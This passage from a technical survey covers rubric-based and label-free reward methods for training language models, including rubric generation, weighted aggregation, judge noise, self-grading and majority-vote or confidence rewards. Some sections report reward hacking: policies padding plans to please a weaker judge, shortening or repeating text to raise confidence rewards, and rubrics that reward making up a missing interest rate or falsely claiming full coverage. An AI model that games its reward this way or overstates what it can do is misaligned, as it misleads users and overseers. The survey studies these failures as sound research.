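Shen and colleagues derive these steps from a bound on the judge's error. Treat each criterion as a vote for one of two responses. Let $\mu$ hold the criteria's edges, meaning how strongly each one's vote leans towards the better response on average, and let $\Sigma$ be the covariance of their errors. If the errors behave the same way whichever response is better, the probability that a vote with weights $w$ picks the worse response satisfies

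$$P(\text{error}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2}\,\frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

A larger fraction means fewer errors. Suppose there are $m$ criteria with equal weights, the same edge $\mu$ and the same error variance $\sigma^2$, and that the errors of any two criteria have correlation $\rho$. The fraction is then

$$\frac{m\mu^2}{\sigma^2\,\big(1+(m-1)\rho\big)}$$

If the errors are independent, twenty criteria make the fraction twenty times as large as one criterion does. If the errors have a correlation of 0.3, twenty criteria make it only three times as large, so a long list of similar criteria adds little. A criterion with a negative edge makes the rubric worse because it reduces the numerator.

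RRD raised GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench to 70.0% with equal weights and to 73.3% with weights that account for correlation. Showing the generator the eight responses, without splitting or filtering, raised it to 66.8%. But on the Chatbot Arena preferences, sample responses alone gave 64.7%, below the 67.1% GPT-4o reached without a rubric, while the full method gave 73.7%.

Much of RRD's benefit on JudgeBench depends on which model writes the sample responses. The best version of RRD reached 62.3% with samples from GPT-4o alone, compared with 72.4% when Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote them all. JudgeBench covers knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding, so Gemini's responses may often have contained the right answer, which the generator could turn into criteria. If so, the samples partly served as reference answers. Although no human wrote them, the method still gets supervision from a stronger model.

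The filter in step 4 also assumes that GPT-4o's responses are better than Llama's on whatever the criterion measures. This assumption is reasonable for medical facts but much weaker for style. A criterion such as "uses headings and bullet points" would pass the filter if GPT-4o happens to format its responses that way.

When Shen and colleagues used RRD for training, the reward rose by up to 160% for Qwen3-4B and 60% for Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 10% to 20% for earlier rubric methods. These percentages are hard to compare because each run measured its reward with its own rubrics, and a stricter rubric gives lower starting scores, which leave more room for improvement. Results on outside benchmarks are better evidence. On the hardest part of HealthBench, the RRD-trained Qwen3-4B gained 12.5 points for completeness and 5.5 for accuracy.

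### Adding outside material

Methods like these can produce very many rubrics. *RubricHub* (2026) is a dataset of about 110,000 questions with rubrics, mostly in medicine, science, instruction following and writing. Its rubrics for writing and medicine average more than 30 criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues describe its method as combining criteria from several models and comparing high-quality responses, so it too relies on model-written responses that it treats as good. Rubric scores in the dataset clearly separate models of different sizes, which is encouraging, but a rubric that favoured long and polished answers might do the same.

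Another approach is to retrieve rubrics that people wrote for similar prompts. For each health question, Dhole found the 20 most similar questions in a training set and gave Qwen3-14B the physicians' rubrics for them as examples. A judge then scored the same responses with the generated rubrics and with the physicians' own. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 with no examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.545 with retrieved ones. The share of physicians' criteria that the generator missed fell from 56% to 41%, though its rubrics also became more repetitive. For the woman in labour, retrieval added practical steps such as preparing for transport, where the first rubric had mostly given general warnings.

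Retrieval requires expert rubrics from the same field, so it reduces the human work without removing it. It may also help weak generators more than strong ones. Tkachenko and colleagues gave expert rubrics from other tasks in the same dataset to GPT-5.1 as examples and saw no improvement. They suggest that the tasks differed too much and that their instructions already covered what the examples could add.

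In *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning* (Mei, Gu and colleagues, 2026), the generator also searches over several rounds for facts, requirements and common mistakes relevant to the prompt. It then turns its findings into criteria that a judge can check separately. For hypertension, it could take a threshold from a current guideline instead of relying on imperfect recall.

Mei and colleagues used such rubrics to train an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on only 1,000 prompts. With rubrics from GPT-5, the model's score on ResearchQA, a benchmark of research questions, rose from 69.9 to 73.7. With expert-written rubrics from existing benchmarks, it rose to 73.2. The experiment varied who wrote the rubrics but not whether the writer could search, so it doesn't show how much searching contributed.

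The policy can also do the research and write the rubrics itself. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 70.2 on ResearchQA after one round and 72.4 after three. On DeepResearchBench, which tests long research reports, three rounds barely changed its score (39.5 against 39.4), while GPT-5's rubrics had raised it to 43.0. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, self-written rubrics raised the score from 81.8 to 85.3.

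When Mei and colleagues deliberately trained a 30-billion-parameter model for too many rounds, its average score on research tasks fell from 51.3 to 22.7 in the fourth round, and training broke down in the fifth. An earlier warning sign was the share of rewards at or near 0 or 1, which jumped from 5.4% in the second round to 19.5% in the third. They recommend stopping when this share exceeds both 15% and twice its previous value.

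### Selecting criteria by pass rates

Rubricon, the method of Tkachenko and colleagues, also checks criteria against real responses, but uses the results at more points in the process. It begins with five responses from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama 3.1 8B. For each criterion $c$, it computes an edge:

$$e(c) = \text{pass rate of the strong model} - \text{pass rate of the weak model}$$

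If the strong model's responses pass a criterion 80% of the time and the weak model's pass it 30% of the time, the edge is 0.5. An edge near zero means the criterion does not separate the two models, and a negative edge suggests that it favors worse responses.

The generator writes five draft rubrics, and Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average edge. It then looks for missing criteria by taking useful ones from the rejected drafts and checking the rubric against every explicit request in the prompt. It also has a model write deliberately bad responses that the rubric might fail to catch, and a response that meets every criterion. A separate reviewer that has not seen the rubric lists what is wrong with the bad responses or missing from the good one, and the generator turns these into new criteria.

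Finally, Rubricon removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and those that a weak or evasive response could satisfy. It might remove criterion 5 from the hypertension rubric because a response that never mentions drugs would pass it. But without that criterion, the rubric would no longer catch a response that told the patient to stop taking their tablets.

Tkachenko and colleagues tested Rubricon by ranking responses from eight recent models with its rubrics and with experts' rubrics. After two rounds of adding and removing criteria, the average rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.428 across four benchmarks, compared with 0.393 for RRD, the best alternative. Agreement with experts is still modest.

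Choosing the best draft raised the correlation only slightly, from 0.359 to 0.364. The deliberately bad responses gave the largest single gain in the first round, raising the correlation from 0.362 to 0.388. Pooling all the criteria from the five drafts gave 0.402, but this used 103 criteria per prompt, compared with 32 for Rubricon.

Rubricon's rubrics also gave better results than RRD's in training. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.739 on unseen HealthBench prompts after GRPO with Rubricon's rubrics and 0.708 with RRD's, a relative gain of 4.5%. The difference held with two other judges.

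However, these headline results are not purely label-free, because both methods' generators received an expert-written response for HealthBench and an expert's reasoning for PRBench, a benchmark of finance and law. They received neither for the other two benchmarks. On one of these, a set of everyday consumer tasks, Rubricon scored 0.385, compared with 0.316 for RRD and 0.333 for a coding agent that could build rubrics by any method. On the other, ProfBench, Rubricon's lead over RRD was well within the margin of error. Tkachenko and colleagues still recommend that experts review the finished rubrics.

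### What a reference answer adds

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, measured the value of a reference more directly. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 3,500 prompts from HealthBench, changing only the source of the reward, and tested it on 1,000 others:

| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge scores the response directly | 23.9% |
| Judge scores the response against a reference answer | 31.7% |
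| Model-written rubric, no reference | 32.0% |
| Model-written rubric, with reference | 35.9% |
| Human-written rubric | 34.8% |

Rubrics written without references raised the score by 8.1 points over direct scoring, and adding references raised it another 3.9, so about two thirds of the total gain came without an answer key. The weakest rubric method scored 32.0%, close to the 31.7% from scoring against a reference. Gunjal and colleagues call this significantly better, but it is more accurate to say that a rubric made up for the missing reference. HealthBench scores responses with rubrics, which probably favours policies trained with rubrics, so their lead over direct scoring might be smaller on another kind of test.

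The choice of generator mattered somewhat less. In a related experiment, Gunjal and colleagues trained policies with reference-free rubrics from six models:

| Rubric generator | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 32.7% |
| Qwen-72B-Instruct | 32.7% |
| o3-mini | 32.4% |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 31.9% |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 31.1% |

Model size did not reliably predict the result, since the 7-billion-parameter Qwen did slightly better than the 32-billion-parameter one. Giving o3-mini the reference answers raised its result from 32.4% to 35.9%, a larger gain than the difference between the best and worst generators.

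One of their medical examples shows how a reference answer can improve a rubric. The question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The standard formula gives 780 milliequivalents, but the reference answer recommends about 150 at first, because correcting the acidosis too fast is dangerous. The rubric therefore makes a dose of about 150 an essential criterion. Without the reference, a generator could easily have written "calculates the correct dose", and the judge could then have accepted 780.

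A reference can be useful even if it isn't an excellent answer. Fine-tuning directly on the expert answers gave 20.4%, far below what rubrics based on references achieved. But a reference can also make a rubric too narrow. When Tkachenko and colleagues compared responses with an expert's answer to find flaws, the generator turned incidental details of that answer into requirements, which would penalise other valid responses.

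Predicting failures from the prompt seems especially hard. Gunjal and colleagues removed all the criteria about likely mistakes from their rubrics, and the policy's score stayed at 37.2%. They suspect a model can't easily guess which mistakes a policy will make. This fits RLCF and Rubricon, where the generator improved after seeing actual flawed responses.

### The gap between model-written and human rubrics

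People can write much better rubrics than models without a reference answer. Zhang and colleagues collected 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse one is often longer, better formatted or more confident. Human experts wrote a rubric for each prompt without seeing either response. The same judges then compared the responses with no rubric, with a rubric they had written themselves, and with the experts' rubric:

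| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Seven judges were each 22 to 28 points more accurate with human-written rubrics than with their own. The judges could evidently apply good criteria but struggled to write them. The benchmark's pairs were chosen to be misleading, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary prompts.

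Using more computation to write rubrics did not improve GPT-4o-mini's accuracy. It fell from 48.0% to 46.8% when the model wrote 32 rubrics for each prompt instead of 4, and repeated revision also lowered it slightly. Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy rose from 75.4% with two human criteria to 85.3% with eight, and even two gave it higher accuracy than any number of criteria it wrote itself.

The generated rubrics were often long, but depending on the method, they included only 26% to 54% of the experts' criteria, and 54% to 76% of their own criteria matched nothing in the experts' rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, though some may be sensible requirements that the experts left out.

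Model-written rubrics can favour the wrong response when the request is flawed. One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries to the MongoDB format in "all the cases", which is not realistic. The experts' rubric required the response to say so and to define what it could cover. The model's rubric required particular software libraries and full coverage, so the judge preferred a response that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years without giving an interest rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, which favoured a response that made up a rate of 3% over one that asked for the rate. A policy trained on such rubrics would learn to guess missing information instead of asking for it.

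Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Support Vector Rubrics*, argue that models can close this gap if they learn criteria from comparisons. Asked what makes a good response, a model tends to list general virtues such as clarity, which both responses may have. Sun and colleagues instead showed a model pairs from HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, and asked which criterion would tell the two responses apart. They collected the results in a bank of about 1,000 criteria. For a new prompt $x$, the method selects six of them and compares responses $a$ and $b$ with

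$$F(x,a,b) = \sum_i \alpha_i(x)\, w_i\, z_i(x,a,b)$$

Here $\alpha_i(x)$ measures how relevant criterion $i$ is to the prompt, $w_i$ is its general importance, and $z_i$ is positive if the judge favours $a$ on that criterion and negative if it favours $b$. If the total is positive, $a$ wins. The method fits $\alpha$ and $w$ to the human preferences, then finds pairs that the formula ranks incorrectly, or correctly by only a small margin, and adds new criteria written for them. The name comes from support vector machines, classifiers whose boundary depends on the examples closest to it.

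On the RubricBench pairs, gpt-oss-120b scored 59.0% with its own rubrics, 82.8% with this method and 83.1% with human rubrics. Four other judges using the bank scored 77.4% to 82.4%. The method still trailed human rubrics on safety, at 83.8% against 92.5%.

This nearly closes the gap in accuracy, but it uses more than 30,000 human preference pairs. Some of RubricBench's pairs also come from HelpSteer3. Sun and colleagues removed training examples that overlapped with the test, but the bank may still reflect the preferences of the same annotators. Most of the improvement comes from the fitted weights rather than the wording of the criteria. With the same six criteria but equal weights, accuracy fell to 64.3%, only about 5 points higher than with the judge's own rubrics. The weights capture human preferences about which criteria matter, and a generator working from the prompt alone does not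 have that information.

Sun and colleagues also found that a model's own rubrics can lower its accuracy on easier comparisons. Across three general benchmarks for judges, gpt-oss-120b averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with rubrics it wrote itself. This may not contradict the HealthBench experiments, where reference-free rubrics were much better than direct scores, because those experiments measured the policy after training. A judge's accuracy on fixed pairs can be a poor predictor of how well the trained policy performs. In the RLCF experiments, Skywork was better than checklists at predicting which response people preferred, yet it produced a policy that followed instructions less reliably. Sun and colleagues did not use their rubrics to train a policy, so the rubrics' value as a reward is still unknown.

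## Turning rubric criteria into a reward

GRPO needs one number for each response, so developers have to decide how to weight and combine the judge's verdicts on a rubric's criteria. They also have to choose which model acts as judge.

### The weighted sum

In explicit aggregation, the judge answers yes or no to each criterion separately, and a program adds up the weights of the criteria that the response meets. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward for a response $y$ to a prompt $x$ as

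$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

Here $w_j$ is the weight of criterion $j$, and $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets it and 0 otherwise. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, however long the rubric is. The usual reward for a maths problem is the special case with one criterion, "the answer is correct".

Gunjal and colleagues had the rubric generator label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and set the weights by hand at 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9. A response earns the 0.9 by avoiding the pitfall. For the hypertension question, suppose the rubric has one criterion of each kind:

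- Essential: advises the user to see a doctor or nurse.
- Important: recommends a specific change of diet.
- Optional: explains its medical terms.
- Pitfall: does not claim that a supplement cures hypertension.

Four responses might then score as follows:

| Response | Essential (1.0) | Important (0.7) | Optional (0.3) | Pitfall avoided (0.9) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | 0.897 | +0.68 |
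| B | Yes | No | Yes | No | 0.448 | −1.41 |
| C | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.655 | −0.44 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1.0 | +1.17 |

The weights add up to 2.9, so A's reward is 2.6/2.9, or 0.897. The mean reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.214, so D's advantage is 0.25/0.214, or +1.17.

C never mentions a doctor, but it still scores higher than B. In their instructions to the generator, Gunjal and colleagues call a response invalid if it misses an essential criterion, but a weighted sum lets other criteria make up for the omission. In a group with three responses like B and one like C, C would get an advantage of +1.73, and the policy would become more likely to leave out the doctor. To prevent this, the essential criterion would need a weight above 1.9, the total weight of the other three.

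If all four responses met every criterion, they would tie at 1.0 and give no signal. Very different responses can also tie. A response that meets only the essential criterion and one that meets only the important and optional criteria both score 1.0/2.9, so a group made up of these two kinds gives no signal either.

### Negative weights

Some rubrics, including HealthBench's, subtract points for bad behaviour instead. Yin, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *RAR^2*, give a version of the formula that leaves negative weights out of the denominator:

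$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_j w_j\, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_j \max(w_j, 0)}$$

In the example, "claims that a supplement cures hypertension" would have a weight of −0.9, and the denominator would be 2.0. The rewards would change to 0.85, 0.20, 0.50 and 1.0, but the advantages would stay the same. Each new reward is the old one multiplied by 1.45, with 0.45 then subtracted, and GRPO cancels both changes.

The choice does matter if the reward can't go below zero. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) clips the reward to the range from 0 to 1. A response that makes the false claim and meets only the optional criterion would score −0.30, and one that makes the claim and meets nothing would score −0.45. After clipping, both score 0, so training can't favor the first, which is slightly better. A rubric with only penalties needs another rule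 because its denominator is zero. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source toolkit for rubric-based judging, starts the score at 1 and subtracts each penalty's share of the total.

Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics also contain sign errors like those in Dhole's. They say that they phrase pitfalls positively, so that meeting the criterion earns points. But one pitfall in their published medical example reads "Does not mention the risks associated with rapid overcorrection", while one in their science example is that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something. Both have a weight of −1, although the first describes a fault and the second a requirement. Any rule that gives all pitfalls the same sign would reward the wrong behaviour in one of these cases.

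### One score for the whole rubric

In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the prompt, the response and the whole rubric, then returns one score. Gunjal and colleagues asked the judge for a whole number from 1 to 10 and rescaled it to between 0 and 1. The judge could rank C below B because of the missing doctor, and it might understand the intended meaning of a badly phrased pitfall. But nobody can check how it weighed the criteria.

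Gunjal and colleagues compared the two methods by training Qwen2.5-7B separately on about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts. They sampled 16 responses per prompt and used GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The rubrics came from reference answers, so the training still needed labels.

Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall. Its relative gains over direct scoring were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. It also did slightly better than scoring responses against a reference answer. GPT-4o-mini was the judge both during training and on HealthBench, so part of the 31% gain may come from learning to write responses that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing because that test has an answer key.

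Explicit aggregation came second among the methods with prompt-specific rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues say fixed weights can be brittle, and confusion over the signs of pitfalls may also have contributed. In a separate HealthBench test, removing the importance labels raised the score slightly, from 37.2% to 38.8%. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%, so the less important criteria were evidently useful.

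Using one generic rubric for every prompt worked poorly. Its four equally weighted criteria were correctness, completeness, concision and usefulness, which leave almost everything to the judge's overall impression.

Gunjal and colleagues also report that rubrics help small judges most. They trained policies on medical prompts with four different judges:

| Judge during training | Rubric, implicit aggregation | Direct scoring | Difference in points |
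|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 27.9% | 25.3% | +2.6 |
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 26.2% | 25.4% | +0.8 |
| Qwen-14B-Instruct | 25.0% | 24.9% | +0.1 |
| Qwen-7B-Instruct | 26.7% | 22.0% | +4.7 |

The 7-billion-parameter judge benefited most, but the 14-billion-parameter one hardly benefited, so this table alone is weak evidence for a trend. A second experiment supports the claim better. Judges of various sizes had to tell clinician-approved answers from versions that o3 had deliberately made worse. Rubrics made every judge more accurate, especially the smaller ones.

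### Criteria that overlap

A weighted sum can count the same quality several times. If a rubric has three criteria about salt, a response that discusses salt thoroughly will probably pass all three. Shen and colleagues address this in RRD with weights that depend on $\Sigma$, the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores:

$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbf{1}$$

Here $\mathbf{1}$ is a vector of ones. Estimating $\Sigma$ requires scored responses but no human labels. Suppose three criteria each have a variance of 1, the first two have a correlation of 0.9, and the third is independent. The weights are then 0.73, 0.73 and 1.0, so the overlapping pair counts for 1.45 instead of 2. This only partly corrects for the overlap, because if all three criteria were equally informative, the weights that minimise Shen and colleagues' bound on the judge's error would be 0.53, 0.53 and 1.0.

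The benefit over weights chosen by a language model was small but consistent. GPT-4o's accuracy was 0.9 points higher on JudgeBench, a difference of only about three pairs, and 1.1 points higher on the much larger set of Chatbot Arena preferences. Llama 3.1 405B improved by similar amounts on both.

*Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence* (Xia, Xu and Shi, 2026) handles overlapping criteria by sorting them into broad dimensions of quality. For chat, these are instruction following, factual reliability, reasoning, communication style and safety. The method computes a weighted sum within each dimension, turns it into an advantage by comparing the responses in the group, and averages the advantages across dimensions. A dimension with eight criteria therefore has no more influence than a dimension with one.

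Qwen3-4B was trained on prompts and model-written rubrics from RubricHub, and its test scores were averaged over the last third of training. When the reward normalised each rubric dimension separately, the model scored 72.5 on Arena-Hard and 55.7 on HealthBench, compared with 67.4 and 53.8 when the reward was a plain weighted sum. The medical rubrics were already the most balanced, which may explain the smaller gain on HealthBench. One risk is that separate normalisation also amplifies noise in any dimension on which the responses barely differ.

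### Verdicts that change when repeated

Judges often give different verdicts on the same response and criterion. Yin and colleagues therefore ask for each verdict $K$ times and estimate how much of the difference between responses is real:

$$\rho_K = \frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2 + \sigma_W^2/K}$$

Here $\sigma_B^2$ is the variance in the probability of passing across responses, and $\sigma_W^2$ is the variance between repeated verdicts on the same response. Suppose half the responses have a 70% chance of passing and the other half a 30% chance. The variances are then 0.04 and 0.21, so only 16% of the variance in single verdicts reflects real differences between responses. Averaging five verdicts raises this to 49%. The method drops a criterion from the reward unless $\rho_K$ is sufficiently likely to be at least one half, but keeps it when there is too little evidence to decide.

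More than 40% of the criterion-level signals on HealthBench were unstable, even though physicians had written the criteria. Filtering them out raised Qwen3-4B's score from 46.2% to 49.7%, and that of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 69.7% to 74.3%. The comparison runs averaged the same number of verdicts, so the gain came from the filter and not just from collecting more verdicts. Results stopped improving at about five verdicts per criterion.

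Making the judge deterministic stops its verdicts from changing, but it is not a good substitute because it lowered agreement with experts by more than 15% compared with a judge that reasoned at length. The filter can't catch a mistake that the judge makes every time.

### Comparing responses criterion by criterion

The methods so far judge each response separately. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Rubric System*, or OpenRS, instead have the judge compare two responses. It first lists the differences between them, then writes weighted criteria about those differences. For each criterion $k$, it gives a score $v_k$ from −2, if the first response is clearly worse, to +2, if it is clearly better. A program combines the scores:

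$$s = \frac{\sum_k w_k v_k}{\sum_k w_k}$$

Suppose the first response gives better dietary advice (+2, weight 0.6) but explains its terms less well (−1, weight 0.4). Its score is 1.2 − 0.4, or 0.8. Instead of comparing every pair, OpenRS picks one response from the group at random and compares the others with it, so a group of eight needs seven comparisons rather than 28. But if the chosen response is very bad, the others may all beat it easily, which makes it hard to tell them apart.

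Jia and colleagues trained a 235-billion-parameter model with each of three rewards. Its average score on five benchmarks was 71.3 with pairwise OpenRS, 69.4 with a version of OpenRS that scored each response separately, and 68.4 with a scalar reward model. Most of pairwise OpenRS's gain over the scalar reward model came from JudgeMark-v2, which tests how well a model judges creative writing. The model scored 54.4 on that benchmark with pairwise OpenRS and 43.8 with the scalar reward model. On EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence, it scored slightly lower with pairwise OpenRS, at 81.2 compared with 82.2. These results are therefore limited evidence that pairwise OpenRS improves the model's own writing.

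OpenRS also uses human labels. Jia and colleagues used about 2,000 human preference pairs to refine the general guidelines the judge uses to write its criteria, and human experts helped adapt those guidelines to particular fields.

### Policies that grade themselves

A clear rubric might make judging easy enough for the policy to do it. Ye and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-32B on 4,000 HealthBench prompts, using the physicians' rubrics. In one run, a frozen copy of the original model was the judge. In others, the current policy judged its own responses, so the judge changed along with the policy. GPT-4.1 then graded the trained policies on 1,000 harder prompts:

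| Judge during training | HealthBench Hard score |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.147 |
| Frozen Qwen3-32B | 0.446 |
| Current policy, temperature 0.6 | 0.486 |
| Current policy, temperature 1.0 | 0.500 |

The gains from self-grading therefore persisted with a stronger judge. It is less clear why the current policy judged better than the frozen copy. Ye and colleagues suggest that the policy's judging improved during training, but in their test with the frozen judge, the trained policy's agreement with physicians rose only from 0.670 to 0.675. Some of the difference may be ordinary variation between runs.

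The model also scored the untrained policy's responses at 0.288, almost twice GPT-4.1's score of 0.147, so self-assigned scores are a poor measure of absolute quality. As the responses grew longer, they also became less concise and less readable. Adding 1,000 verdicts from GPT-4.1 to the training data improved the smaller Qwen3-8B but made Qwen3-32B worse.

Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025), in *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to write research plans, using a frozen copy of the same model as the judge. Other models extracted research goals, ten-item rubrics and reference solutions from published papers. Only the judge received the rubric and reference solution. For each rubric item, it checked the plan for violations of seven general guidelines, such as vague proposals or overlooked flaws, and passed the item only if it found none.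 The reward was the share of items passed, minus 1 if the plan was longer than 750 words or in the wrong format.

Machine-learning experts compared plans from the original and trained models for 100 research goals and preferred the trained model's in 70% of their judgements. They gave its plans an average of 7.89 out of 10, compared with 7.31 for the original model's. But they found its plans less feasible, preferring them on that criterion only 36.4% of the time.

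This success depended on stopping training in time. The policy's self-graded scores kept rising throughout training, but after about step 120 they began to diverge from the scores given by Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger judge. The later plans contained unnecessary details that may have inflated the weaker judge's scores. Goel and colleagues used Claude's scores to choose the version from step 100, and they note that developers of the most capable models would need human experts for this, since no stronger model exists to act as judge.

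The grading procedure mattered at least as much as the judge's size. Claude scored a 4-billion-parameter policy at 12.0% before training. Training with a judge of the same size raised the score to 21.7%, and a 30-billion-parameter judge raised it to 23.3% with twice as many training steps. Removing the penalty for drifting from the original policy increased this to 29.7%. The score fell to 19.8% without the seven guidelines and to 20.9% without the goal-specific rubrics.

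### The cost of judging

Separate verdicts multiply the number of calls to the judge:

| Method | Responses per prompt | Average number of criteria | Judge calls per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit aggregation (Gunjal and colleagues) | 16 | 7.5 | 16 |
| Explicit aggregation (Gunjal and colleagues) | 16 | 7.5 | 120 |
| Self-grading (Ye and colleagues) | 4 | 11 | 44 |
| Autorubric (Rao and Callison-Burch) | 8 | 7.4 | About 60 |

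Xia and colleagues make fewer calls by having the judge return all its verdicts on a response at once. Rao and Callison-Burch recommend separate calls, because when a judge scores several criteria together, its verdict on one may affect the others. With 16 responses and 11 criteria, repeating the judging five times would mean 880 verdicts per prompt instead of 176.

Running judge calls in parallel saves time but requires more hardware. Jia and colleagues used 128 GPUs for their judge, and scoring still took 45% of each training step. In Ye and colleagues' run with a frozen judge, scoring took 254 of the 390 seconds in an early step. Self-grading cut this to 130 seconds and freed the 32 GPUs that had run the separate judge.

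Small experiments can be cheap. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model using 402 prompts with complex instructions and expert-written rubrics, holding out a fifth of the prompts for validation. Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, and its calls cost about $12 over 50 training steps. The average validation score rose from 0.756 to 0.795 at step 25, the best of ten checkpoints, but this probably exaggerates the gain because they chose the checkpoint using the same prompts. When GPT-5.4-mini graded new responses from the original and trained models, the improvement was only 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance.

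## Rewards from agreement and confidence

Agreement and confidence rewards don't need a judge, unlike overall scores and rubrics. The training program samples several responses and computes the reward from how often their answers match, or from the probabilities the policy gave to its own words. Apart from the prompts, these rewards use no information from outside the policy, so they require few resources but are unusually easy to increase without improving the responses.

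### Majority voting

Majority voting treats the policy's most common answer as if it were correct. *TTRL* (2025), whose name stands for test-time reinforcement learning, used it to train models on test questions without looking up the answers. The program samples $N$ responses to a question, extracts the final answer $a_i$ from each, and takes the most frequent one as the pseudo-label $\hat{a}$. A response earns 1 if it matches the pseudo-label and 0 otherwise:

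$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[a_i = a], \qquad r_i = \mathbb{1}[a_i = \hat{a}]$$

The method works surprisingly well in mathematics. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites one of its original results, in which training raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's 64-sample majority vote on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, from 66.4% to 85.2%. The trained model's single answers were also more accurate on average than the original model's vote, so it had learned more than to repeat its old majority answers.

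Suppose a policy answers a maths problem eight times. Five responses give 12, which is wrong, and three give 15, which is right. The majority vote picks 12, so responses that give 12 get a reward of 1 and the others get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484, so GRPO gives each wrong response an advantage of about +0.77 and each right one −1.29. With an answer key, each right response would have had +1.29 and each wrong one −0.77. The vote therefore reverses the sign of every advantage, and the right responses get the larger advantages in magnitude because they are rarer.

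Now suppose all eight responses are wrong, two of them agree on 12, and the other six give six different answers. The pseudo-label is wrong again, but only two responses get a reward they don't deserve. The other six correctly get 0, so 75% of the rewards are right. *CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes this "lucky hit" as the usual explanation of why voting can work on problems that the policy mostly gets wrong.

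A high share of correct rewards, such as the 75% here, can hide a harmful update. With voting, the two matching responses get +1.73 each and the other six get −0.58 each, so the policy learns to prefer one wrong answer to six others. With an answer key, all eight responses would have scored 0 and the problem would not have affected the policy. In *TRUER*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that about 94% of the rewards were still correct late in a run on MATH-500, but that 82% of the remaining errors were rewards for wrong answers.

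### Low entropy and self-certainty

Confidence rewards don't compare answers at all. They use the probabilities that the policy assigns to each possible next token while it writes. One common version rewards low entropy, where the entropy $H$ is zero if the policy is certain of the next token and high if many tokens are about equally likely. Another rewards self-certainty, the distance between the policy's distribution and a uniform distribution $U$ over the whole vocabulary:

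$$r_{\text{entropy}} = -\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} H\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big), \qquad r_{\text{certainty}} = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})\big)$$

If only two tokens were possible and the policy gave each a probability of 50%, the entropy would be 0.69 and the self-certainty 0. With probabilities of 90% and 10%, the entropy would be 0.33 and the self-certainty 0.51. A response with the 90/10 split at every token would receive a higher reward than one with the 50/50 split throughout, whether or not it was correct.

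How a policy exploits one of these rewards depends on the reward's formula. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 maths problems with five of these rewards (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards). When the reward was the probability of the whole response, the responses became too short, because every extra token lowers that probability. Entropy rewards led to repetition, because a phrase is easy to predict once it has appeared several times. Training was most stable with self-certainty and majority voting, which did not collapse during the first pass through the data.

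Unlike a vote, a confidence reward can be computed for any text, including advice on hypertension. But it would probably give a very high score to a response that repeated "consult your doctor" in every paragraph.

### How sharpening turns into collapse

He and colleagues argue that all these rewards do the same thing, which is to sharpen preferences the policy already has. Let $p$ be the probability of the majority answer, and let $\beta$ be the strength of the penalty for drifting from the current policy. If the training fully optimised the current reward, the new probability would be

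$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta} + 1 - p}$$

This multiplies the odds in favour of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. A real update goes only part of the way. In the first eight-sample example, if the odds doubled each round, collapse would happen like this:

1. The wrong answer starts with odds of 5 to 3, a probability of 62.5%. It wins most votes.
2. Its odds rise to 10 to 3, or 77%, and it wins even more of them.
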